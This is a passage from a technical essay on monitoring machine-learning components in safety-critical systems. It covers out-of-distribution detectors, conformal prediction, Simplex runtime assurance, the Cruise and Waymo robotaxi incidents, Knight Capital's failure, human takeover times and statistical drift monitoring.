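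Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough alone to make detection learnable, but they find conditions under which it is. One is that a known minimum distance separates the two kinds of input. A detector can then accept every input within that distance of a training example, since none of these can be unfamiliar, and reject the rest. Its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. Detection is also learnable if the two kinds do not overlap and the probability of at least one of them changes smoothly from one input to the next. In both cases, developers can calculate in advance how many examples they need only if the familiar inputs lie within a region of limited size.

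These results help explain why detectors often do well on benchmarks that contrast very different images, such as animals and house numbers. Fog is a harder case because it thickens gradually, leaving no gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work in every setting.

Developers also cannot confirm in advance that the favourable conditions hold. According to the National Academies' Finding 3-7, learned components, particularly those that detect novelty or departures from the operating domain, rest on assumptions that "cannot be checked prior to deployment". The main assumption is that the training data vary in every important way that new inputs will. A team can leave some known novelties out of training, test the detector on them, and plot how its performance improves as training includes more of the others. But the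 error estimate applies to future novelties only if they resemble the known ones.

### Three monitors for a landing system

In the landing study, Dario and colleagues compared different monitors on the same images with the same measures. They started with 12,212 synthetic images and discarded the 36 percent that lay outside the operational design domain. They trained a small detection network on 6,410 of the remaining images, which showed 22 runways, and used the rest for validation. The test set contained 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, outlined it too inaccurately, or detected one that was not there. The monitors ran in series, checking operating conditions first, then image properties, and then the network's internal values with the box monitor.

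Residual hazard is the share of cases in which the model errs and no monitor stops the error. Without monitors it was 0.202, so the network erred on about 20 percent of the images. The table shows results per 1,000 images. Dario and colleagues call the errors stopped the safety gain, and the errors missed are the residual hazard. The last column gives the availability cost as the share of correct outputs lost because a monitor rejected them. Dario and colleagues report this cost as a share of all images, so their figure for the three monitors together is 0.311.

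| Monitors in use | Errors stopped | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Share of correct outputs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 46 | 156 | 159 | 20% |
| Image properties | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19% |
| Internal values | 40 | 162 | 66 | 8% |
| Conditions and properties | 74 | 127 | 275 | 34% |
| Conditions and internal values | 74 | 127 | 203 | 25% |
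| Properties and internal values | 71 | 131 | 202 | 25% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 39% |

The monitors caught partly different errors, so together they caught 48 percent of all errors, about twice as many as any single monitor. But they also rejected 39 percent of the correct outputs. Among the images that passed all three monitors, 17.7 percent were still errors, compared with 20.2 percent of all images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have left that percentage at about 20, so the gain was small given how many correct outputs were rejected. About 38 percent of the box monitor's alarms flagged actual errors, compared with about 22 percent for each of the others.

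These figures make the operating-conditions monitor look a little worse than it is. It is meant to keep the system inside the domain it was designed for, so losing a correct output outside that domain arguably shouldn't count against it. The study's strict standard for outlining the runway also raises the error rate. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors leave too little availability for safety-critical systems.

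A further experiment used test images damaged with extra brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The damage did not change the recorded position and attitude of the aircraft, so the operating-conditions monitor could not detect it and was left out of the experiment. The table converts some of the results into shares of errors and of correct outputs.

| Test images | Images with errors | Errors stopped by image properties | Correct outputs lost to image properties | Errors stopped by internal values | Correct outputs lost to internal values |
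|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% | Nearly 100% | 12% | 17% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

Under noise, the image-properties monitor stopped every error by rejecting nearly every image. The same was true wherever the residual hazard fell to zero. Rejecting everything in heavy fog is reasonable for a system designed for clear weather, but a monitor can do that without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. More worryingly, medium frosted blur nearly doubled the network's errors, but the monitor rejected about as many images as before, presumably because this blur hardly changes the four properties.

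The box monitor did worst under heavy noise, when the network most needed checking. It stopped 6 percent of the errors and rejected 46 percent of the correct outputs. This is likely because the monitor checks the network's internal values for each detected runway, so it has nothing to check when noise hides the runway completely and the network detects nothing.

### Checking outputs over time

Yang and Wang's framework, FAME, can catch some missed detections by comparing a model's outputs across frames. They call these errors silent failures because the model gives no sign of them. They tested FAME on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their main rule was that whenever the detector classifies an object within 30 metres ahead as a pedestrian, it must keep detecting that object with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames.

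The detector failed in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one scenario, the car turned into low sun and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a nearby pedestrian had disappeared without leaving the area. The monitor gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios and used less than 0.1 percent of the detector's computing time.

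The monitor caught 29 of 31 failures, or 93.5 percent, but with so small a sample the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 79 to 99 percent. It might therefore miss as many as one failure in five or as few as one in a hundred. It raised no false alarms in ordinary scenarios, but could still raise them in up to 3.6 percent of such scenarios. Yang and Wang defined a failure as a breach of the property that the monitor checks, so the result is weak evidence about whether it catches other kinds of error.

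In both missed failures, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule covers only objects that the detector classifies as pedestrians, so it never applied. Yang and Wang propose an additional rule that the detector must not label a real pedestrian as a statue. This rule would be useful for checking test results, but a monitor on the road could not apply it without another way of recognising real pedestrians.

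### When the model and its monitor fail together

In the statue cases, the monitor depended on the same classification that it was supposed to check. More generally, the probability that an error gets through is

P(error and no alarm) = P(error) × P(no alarm, given an error).

The share of errors a monitor misses can be much higher in service than in testing. Suppose a model errs in 100 of every million frames, and its monitor misses 5 percent of the errors in a test. We would then expect 5 undetected errors per million frames. But if nearly all errors in service occur in thick fog, and the monitor misses 80 percent of those, the actual number is close to 80 per million.

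In the landing study, heavy noise raised the network's error rate from 20 to 82 percent and the box monitor's miss rate from 80 to 94 percent. Undetected errors therefore rose from 16 to 77 percent of images.

Butler and Finelli's objection to redundant programs applies here, because engineers have to measure how often the model and monitor fail together instead of assuming that they fail independently. This requires many real errors. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need to see the monitor catch about 300 errors without a miss to show that it misses fewer than 1 percent. If the model errs in 1 of 10,000 frames, they would need to label about three million frames to find 300 errors.

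Shared failures are especially likely when the model and monitor learn from the same data. The National Academies explain that a network learns to represent only the features its training task requires. If a new object differs from familiar ones only in features the network does not represent, the network produces the same internal values for it as for a familiar object, and a monitor that reads those values cannot detect the difference. Training on more varied data helps, but cannot guarantee that the network represents every difference that will matter.

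A separate source of information makes shared failures less likely. The monitor for missed people uses DINO as that source, and the landing system uses satellite positioning. But thick fog can hide a person from both the detector and DINO, and Zimmermann and colleagues warn that an attacker might design an image to fool both. Satellite positioning does not depend on the camera, but it cannot show whether the network has outlined the runway correctly.

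### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a threshold with a proven limit on how often it will fail. In the usual version, developers take N calibration cases that played no part in training and for which they have the right answers. They give each case a score, such as the size of the model's error, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. If they accept a miss rate of ε, they compute

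k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number,

and use the k-th smallest score, s₍ₖ₎, as the threshold. The score s of a new case then satisfies

P(s ≤ s₍ₖ₎) ≥ 1 − ε.

For example, suppose a model estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, and developers measure its error in 19 calibration cases. For 90 percent coverage, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the three largest errors are 2.1, 2.6 and 3.4 metres, the 18th smallest is 2.6 metres. The system therefore reports each new distance as its estimate plus or minus 2.6 metres. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with the 19 calibration errors, so it has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the threshold.

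For a classifier, the same method produces a set of labels that contains the right one at least 90 percent of the time. A set that includes both "pedestrian" and "shadow" can trigger an alarm. The proof does not require the model to be accurate, because a poor model produces wider ranges or larger sets.

The coverage is an average over cases. If a tenth of driving takes place in fog, coverage could be 95 percent in clear weather and only 45 percent in fog, and the average would still be 90 percent. The coverage is also an average over possible calibration samples. With only 19 calibration cases, about one sample in 20 would produce a threshold with true coverage below about 77 percent. A larger sample reduces this variation but not the difference between clear weather and fog.

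The proof also requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Distribution shift breaks this condition. If all the calibration images come from summer, the first image with snow is more likely to have an unusually large error. The National Academies note that calibration needs comparatively little data, but that the data should match deployment conditions as closely as possible.

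The National Academies also mention methods that adjust the calibration during use. In the distance example, a simple version would widen the range by 9 centimetres after each miss and narrow it by 1 centimetre after each success. These adjustments balance when one case in ten is a miss, so over a long period the miss rate settles near 10 percent even if conditions change. That rate is only an average, and the misses may all come in the first minutes of a snowstorm. The system must also receive the right answer soon after each prediction. A vehicle can often measure a distance better as it gets closer, but a hospital may wait days to find out whether a patient had sepsis.

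Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, use the method to warn test pilots, who fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known. They calibrate the monitor on failures, which directly limits the miss rate given that a failure is coming. In simulation, they repeated a rudder manoeuvre with randomly varied aircraft characteristics until 50 runs had become unsafe, which they defined as a sideways acceleration of at least 0.5 g. The monitor then works as follows:

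1. It predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead from the three latest readings.
2. It computes the squared distance from the predicted state to the nearest unsafe example and subtracts the squared distance to the nearest safe one. A low score indicates danger.
3. It raises an alarm if the score is at or below a threshold, which the conformal formula sets from the scores of the 50 unsafe runs.

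Feldman and colleagues built the monitor ten times from different simulated data and tested it on 500 further runs. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. But with 50 recorded failures, the formula cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would require 999 recorded failures. A simulator can easily produce that many, but the guarantee would cover a real aircraft only if the aircraft's characteristics resemble a random draw from the simulated range.

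The formula also places no limit on false alarms, since a monitor that sounds constantly never misses a failure. In the tests, this monitor raised no alarm on most safe flights and outperformed all but one of the alternatives. The exception was a simpler monitor that based its score on the predicted sideways acceleration, the quantity that defined an unsafe run. Feldman and colleagues designed their more general score for cases where engineers cannot write the safety limit as a simple formula. With either monitor, a pilot has only a quarter of a second between the alarm and the failure.

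## What should happen after an alarm?

An alarm prevents harm only if an effective response follows. The flight-test monitor's quarter-second warning is too short for a pilot to do much but long enough for a computer to start a response that engineers have prepared. Such a corrective action has to meet four requirements:

1. The system can reach a safe state and stay in it.
2. It has enough time to get there before harm occurs.
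3. The fallback, the simpler or more cautious system that takes over, works in the situation that caused the alarm.
4. A rule determines when normal operation may resume.

A pain pump can usually meet all four requirements by stopping its motor until a nurse restarts it. Stopping the motor takes only a moment and does not depend on knowing why the dose was too high. Each requirement is harder to meet for cars and aircraft that rely on learned models.

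### Time to reach a safe state

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Half a second passes between the obstacle coming into view and the brakes taking hold, and the car then slows by 6 metres per second every second. The distance it needs is

v × t + v² ÷ (2a) = 25 × 0.5 + 25² ÷ (2 × 6) = 12.5 + 52.1 ≈ 65 metres.

If fog hides the obstacle until it is 50 metres away, the car will hit it at about 13 metres per second (48 km/h), even though the detector and monitor both worked. On a slippery road that halves the braking force, the car needs 117 metres to stop.

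Measures that reduce false alarms use up some of this distance. If a monitor waited 1.5 seconds to confirm a hazard over several frames, the car would travel another 37.5 metres before the alarm.

### Runtime assurance

Engineers have a standard design for corrective action, called runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. The standards body ASTM has adopted the idea for unmanned aircraft in its standard F3269, whose revision Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues discuss in *ASTM F3269*. The design works as follows:

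1. A complex controller, which may contain learned models, proposes a command. Nobody assumes that the command is safe.
2. A monitor checks the state of the vehicle against safety limits. The monitor is conventional software that engineers verify separately.
3. If the check passes, a switch sends the complex controller's command to the vehicle.
4. If the check fails, the switch gives control to a verified backup. The backup computes safe commands all the time, so it is ready to take over at once.

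Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup, which can all be fairly simple. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses, the backup need not do everything the complex controller does. It might only slow the vehicle to a stop. According to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the learned part "may still contain surprises", but these should not affect the system's safety.

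The design guarantees safety under two conditions. The vehicle must start in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the backup can keep it safe for as long as necessary. At each check, the monitor may leave the complex controller in charge only if every state the vehicle could reach by the next check is also recoverable. The backup can then still take over at the next check, and the same reasoning applies to every later check.

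In the braking example, suppose the monitor checks the gap to the obstacle every tenth of a second. At a steady 25 metres per second, the car covers 2.5 metres between checks and needs 64.6 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup once the gap falls below about 67 metres. If the complex controller could accelerate between checks, the limit would have to be higher.

The backup does not always have to be verified software. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, describes systems that repeatedly compute the path the backup would follow and check that it is safe. If a new path fails the check, the vehicle can follow the last one that passed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that runtime checks can replace advance verification of the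 backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions among simulated F-16 aircraft, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

### Aircraft taxiing and the return to normal

Taxiing is a good case for runtime assurance. Darren Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace built a demonstration on Boeing's taxiing platform, in which a neural network guides the aircraft. The team simulated a defect in the network, and according to the project's page on Assured Autonomy, the monitoring system intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes several different monitors and formally derived versions of the most critical components. The demonstration shows that the design can contain this kind of defect, but does not give a failure rate.

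*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, applies the ASTM design to a similar system in a flight simulator. A network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line and its heading error. A simple controller then steers the aircraft at a constant low speed. The monitor also receives signals from the navigation system, so it does not have to rely on the camera alone. Stopping is usually an adequate response at taxiing speed, unless another aircraft is about to use the runway.

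Their version has two networks and tries the other one before resorting to the fallback. In one test, dirt covered part of the camera lens. The first network performed better overall but failed when the dirt was in certain places, while the second was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt. The monitor can switch to the second network when dirt appears where the first is weak. This keeps the aircraft moving, but the developers must identify each network's weaknesses in advance.

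The fourth requirement, a rule for returning to normal, is easy to overlook. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the original Simplex design, the backup keeps control forever once it takes over, so one false alarm could end a flight's mission. But if the complex controller regains control as soon as the alarm clears, the system may switch back and forth, and abrupt changes can damage the vehicle. An example rule from He and Schumann prevents this by letting the system switch to a particular network only if the image has been poor for at least 10 seconds and that network has not been active in the past 20 seconds.

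A delay of this length is acceptable when choosing between two working networks, but not in an emergency on a motorway, where a car covers 250 metres in 10 seconds. Designers therefore generally want a fast switch to the backup and a slow return from it. Phan and colleagues add a rule for returning control to the neural controller, which they retrain during operation. They tried this on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically. Retraining may correct the behaviour that set off the alarm, but the new controller needs testing again.

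### Why the design transfers badly to perception

The Simplex guarantee depends on the monitor having accurate information about the vehicle's surroundings. If the monitor relies on a detector that misses a pedestrian, it will calculate that the road is clear and leave the complex controller in charge. The proof's reasoning is still correct, but its assumption about what is on the road is false.

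Conventional safety monitors avoid this by measuring the same thing in another way, as the taxiing system does with its navigation signals. But no navigation system records where pedestrians are, and Dario and colleagues point out that a second measurement is difficult for computer vision because there is no straightforward alternative to neural networks.

A partial solution is to detect obstacles without identifying them. A laser or radar sensor can often show that something is on the road ahead, and the car can brake without knowing what it is. But braking hard for a plastic bag may cause a rear-end collision. Detection alone is also enough only for responses that need little knowledge of the scene. Stopping in the lane needs less than pulling over to the kerb, and a crash in San Francisco showed how much that difference can matter.

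### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver struck a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then moved off again with her underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from the reports of investigators whom Cruise had hired:

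| Time after the Cruise car hit the woman | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The software classifies the impact as a side collision |
| 1.78 seconds | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 seconds | The car starts to pull over, dragging the woman |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect to the car while it is still moving |
| 5.8 seconds | Wheel slip causes the car to begin slowing to a stop |
| 8.8 seconds | The car stops for good after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

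The pull-over was the planned corrective action. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which Cruise filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains that the type of collision determined whether the car stayed still or left the traffic lane. The software classified this one as a side collision, so the car pulled over. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car would stay still in the same situation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes a later agreement with prosecutors in which Cruise also accepted that its system had not detected the woman under the car.

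The fallback failed the third requirement because it depended on the same perception system that had lost track of the pedestrian. The car's bodywork hid the area near and under it from the laser sensors. A side camera showed her legs, but the software did not recognise them as legs. Cruder signals worked better. The car had initially braked because something occupied the space ahead, although it was no longer tracking a person there. Later, the slipping wheel ended a manoeuvre that might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

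Industry standards call the stopped state at the end of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that this name overstates its safety, because the standard requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. He argues that after a collision, the system should locate every nearby pedestrian, including anyone who may be under the car, before moving again. A short wait for remote staff would also have been justified and might have prevented the dragging, since they connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have avoided such pauses because its stationary cars had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic in earlier incidents.

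### When every car stops at once

That criticism had merit, because a response that is safe for one car can be dangerous for a fleet. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But it also describes a spike in confirmation requests that created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

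SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives a more serious account in its report of a March 2026 city hearing. It says over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, a figure that does not appear in Waymo's account. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

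Remote confirmation works well when requests arrive independently, but a power cut causes many cars to send requests at the same time. If 600 cars each send a request at once, and 20 assistants each need a minute per request, the last car will wait half an hour. These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car. Smith also notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately.

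Smith, a law scholar, also questions whether a car that pauses in a live lane has reached a minimal risk condition. He argues that if it pauses where a human driver would not, regulators should perhaps classify it as a system that needs a person to take over, rather than one that can manage alone. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, so an earthquake or fire could make remote help unavailable when many cars need it.

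Waymo's main technical change has been to send its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the human checks the company had introduced as a precaution.

Two incidents in 2026 suggest that the problem affects more than one company and has more than one cause. On March 31, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze in Wuhan, China, some on elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Police told Caixin Global (2026) and other outlets that nobody was hurt and that they suspected a system failure. China then suspended new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). In July, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked traffic for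 hours, as Trock (2026) describes in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. A car with a flat battery cannot move out of the way, so a fallback that involves waiting needs a time limit.

### Knight Capital had no procedure for stopping

Trading firms usually have a simple fallback, which is to disconnect a faulty program from the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how Knight Capital, a large US broker, did not do so in time on August 1, 2012. Its order router was conventional software rather than a learned model, but the case shows what can happen when a firm has not defined a corrective action.

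Knight had installed new code on seven of its router's eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function that no longer counted the shares it had bought or sold. When 212 customer orders reached that server, it kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes and ultimately lost over $460 million.

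Knight had plenty of warning. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff also saw a large position building at the opening. The account holding it had a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not block further orders. The tool that displayed Knight's positions raised no automatic alarms and did not show the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them.

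The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the program while it was still trading. One attempt removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those as well. An automatic rule that stopped all orders once the account passed its limit would not have required anyone to diagnose the fault. But stopping would not have undone the trades already made. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short, and their value could still change. The safe state in finance therefore also requires a plan for closing positions, and acting early keeps them small.

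### Handing over to a person

Knight's staff were in effect the fallback, and many machine learning systems also rely on people to step in. A person can often make sense of a situation that the model cannot handle. But the person needs time to understand it, and may have stopped paying attention because the system usually works.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to act after a request to take over. Adding this to the half-second delay in the braking example raises the distance needed to stop from 65 to about 132 metres. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or looking away from the road. Many of the studies involved urgent situations, to which people respond faster. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton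 (2017) let drivers in a simulator choose when to take over, and the time ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 25 metres per second, the slowest driver would have travelled over 600 metres. A designer who plans for the average driver will therefore give many people too little time.

Hospital staff have more time to respond to an alarm, but they receive far more of them. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of prescription warnings and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of them. Many of those decisions were probably right, since a warning may not be relevant to the patient. But clinicians may start to dismiss useful warnings too, which is called alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker,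 Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found evidence of this, as clinicians became about 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one during a patient's visit. A sepsis model that produces 24 false alerts for each correct one may therefore make clinicians less likely to act on the correct ones, and the model only helps patients if they do.

People can also trust a system too much. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 percent. The setting was artificial, and the radiologists had no chance to learn how often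 the system erred. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to treat a human check as independent of the model when the person sees the model's answer first.

### Slowing down, abstaining and second readings

Corrective action can still help with learned models despite these failures, because many useful responses need neither a perfect fallback nor a fast human reaction. For example, if the car in the braking example halves its speed when visibility drops, it needs only 19 metres to stop instead of 65. It can slow down before any particular hazard appears, and a false alarm only makes the journey longer.

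A model can also abstain after an alarm, and medical imaging provides some of the best evidence for this approach. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) tested a model that made a decision only when it was confident and referred the other images to a radiologist. On data from outside the original screening sites, the model alone detected 84.6 percent of cancers, compared with the radiologists' 87.2 percent, and raised more false positives. With referral, the model decided 63 percent of cases, and the combined detection rate was 2.6 percentage points higher than that of the radiologists alone, with slightly fewer false positives. This was a simulation using past decisions, so it assumes that radiologists would judge the referred images as well as they had before.

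*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports early results from a randomised trial of a related approach in about 80,000 women in Sweden. Normally, two radiologists read every image. In the AI group, two radiologists read the images that the model scored as highest risk, and one radiologist read the rest. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in this group and 5.1 in the other, with a similar rate of false alarms and 44 percent fewer readings. The model also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the gain may not come only from choosing which images to read twice.

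Referral suits screening because the image can wait and the second reader is good at the task without the model's help. But referral misses errors that the model makes with confidence. It also needs enough staff for days when the model abstains unusually often. If a radiology department plans for the 37 percent of images that the model in the simulation referred, and a new scanner then makes the model unsure of every image, the radiologists will have 2.7 times as many images to read as planned.

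## Can a deployed model be verified continually?

To verify a learned model continually, somebody has to keep comparing its outputs with the right answers. An infusion pump can repeat its self-test at every start because its makers know what result each test should give. A hospital or lender using a learned model often has to wait for the right answer, and in some cases never learns it.

### Drift and accuracy

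Many monitoring systems avoid this problem by watching for drift, which is distribution shift that develops over time. They compare groups of cases, such as this month's loan applicants and last year's, whereas the runtime monitors described earlier judge cases as they arrive. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, separate two kinds of statistical test. One asks whether the new data follow the same distribution as the old. The other asks whether the model's performance M has fallen by more than an acceptable amount τ:

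M(before) − M(now) > τ.

Only the performance test can verify the model, because it checks the postcondition. A test on the inputs checks only whether part of the model's precondition still holds.

The two tests can give different results. If a hospital starts to admit more elderly patients, a drift monitor may raise an alarm even though the model is just as accurate for them. It is more dangerous when the model becomes less accurate and the monitor raises no alarm. For example, criminals can change how they commit fraud while keeping their transactions similar to ordinary ones. Statisticians use the term concept drift when the right answers change for the same inputs. If the distribution of inputs stays exactly the same, no test that uses only inputs can detect the change.

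Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, describes the population stability index as the most common monitoring measure in financial services. It sorts cases into bands and adds up the following quantity for each band:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share).

Analysts usually treat a population stability index above 0.2 as a significant shift. If applicants are divided into high and low incomes and the high-income share rises from 50 to 70 percent, the index is 0.17. The formula does not take into account whether anyone repaid a loan.

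Solozobov tested a combination of such measures on about 590,000 transactions from a public fraud dataset, after adding artificial changes. The monitor detected changes to the inputs in every test period but missed changes that did not affect the inputs. Another method estimates accuracy from the model's own probabilities, so 100 predictions made with 90 percent confidence count as 90 correct answers. Concept drift makes those probabilities unreliable, and the estimate is then usually too high.

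### How long it takes to notice a decline

Even when the right answers are available, a performance test needs many cases. Suppose a model had a sensitivity of 85 percent in validation, meaning that it caught 85 percent of patients with a disease. A hospital wants to know whether this has fallen to 75 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real fall, which statisticians call 80 percent power. The number of true cases it needs is

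n = [(1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) ÷ (0.85 − 0.75)]² ≈ 91.

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and reflect the chosen false-alarm rate and power. The hospital would conclude that the model had declined if the model caught 71 or fewer of the 91 cases. At two cases a week, collecting them would take about 45 weeks, during which the weakened model would miss about nine more patients than the original. Detecting a smaller fall, to 80 percent, would take 342 cases, or more than three years. For a group with a tenth of the cases, checked separately, detecting even the larger fall would take nearly nine years.

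The hospital would not want to wait for the 91st case if the first 20 went badly. But repeating the test after every case would give it many chances of a false alarm. A sequential test is designed for repeated checking. One of the best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which keeps a running total. In this example, it could work as follows:

1. Start at zero.
2. Add 4 for each case the model misses and subtract 1 for each case it catches, but never let the total fall below zero.
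3. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

The weights reflect how strongly each result points to the lower sensitivity. A miss is 0.25 ÷ 0.15 times as likely at 75 percent sensitivity as at 85 percent, and a catch is 0.75 ÷ 0.85 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.51 and −0.13, a ratio of roughly 4 to −1. On average, the total falls by 0.25 per case at 85 percent sensitivity and rises by the same amount at 75 percent. The floor at zero prevents a long good period from hiding a later decline.

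A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones:

| Threshold | Average time to a false alarm at 85% sensitivity | Average time to detect a fall to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 cases (32 weeks) | 21 cases (11 weeks) |
| 20 | 422 cases (4 years) | 55 cases (28 weeks) |
| 30 | 1,914 cases (18 years) | 93 cases (47 weeks) |

The middle threshold looks reasonable for one model. A hospital that ran 50 such monitors would get a false alarm about once a month and would have to investigate each one.

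### Late and missing outcomes

These times assume that the hospital learns each outcome at once. A lender may wait months or years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and customers may take weeks to report a fraudulent card payment. This delay adds to the time needed to collect enough cases. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) illustrates this with a mental health model and a detector that raises an alarm when the share of correct positive predictions drops by more than 5 percent. In a simulation of 20 steps, the alarms came several steps late when outcomes were delayed by a week, and never came when the delay was a month. The missing alarms were partly due to the short simulation, since a month equalled 18 steps and left the detector almost no outcomes to examine.

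Some decisions prevent the outcome that would show whether they were right. A lender that refuses an applicant, for example, cannot observe whether that person would have repaid the loan. It can check the default rate among approved borrowers, but a model that wrongly refuses good applicants may look excellent by that measure. To find out, the lender could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but it would have to accept some extra defaults.

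Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias, which arises when a test result affects whether doctors check for the disease. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and a model flags 75 of them. Doctors investigate everyone it flags but only a fifth of the others, so they find all 75 flagged cases and 5 of the 25 missed ones. The model's sensitivity then appears to be 94 percent (75 of 80 cases), when it is actually 75 percent.

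Checking a deployed model against a quicker substitute for the true outcome can help. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. The reports may arrive much sooner than a final diagnosis, but both the reports and the extraction can be wrong. A report is also not an independent check if the radiologist saw the imaging model's prediction before writing it.

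### When a prediction changes the outcome

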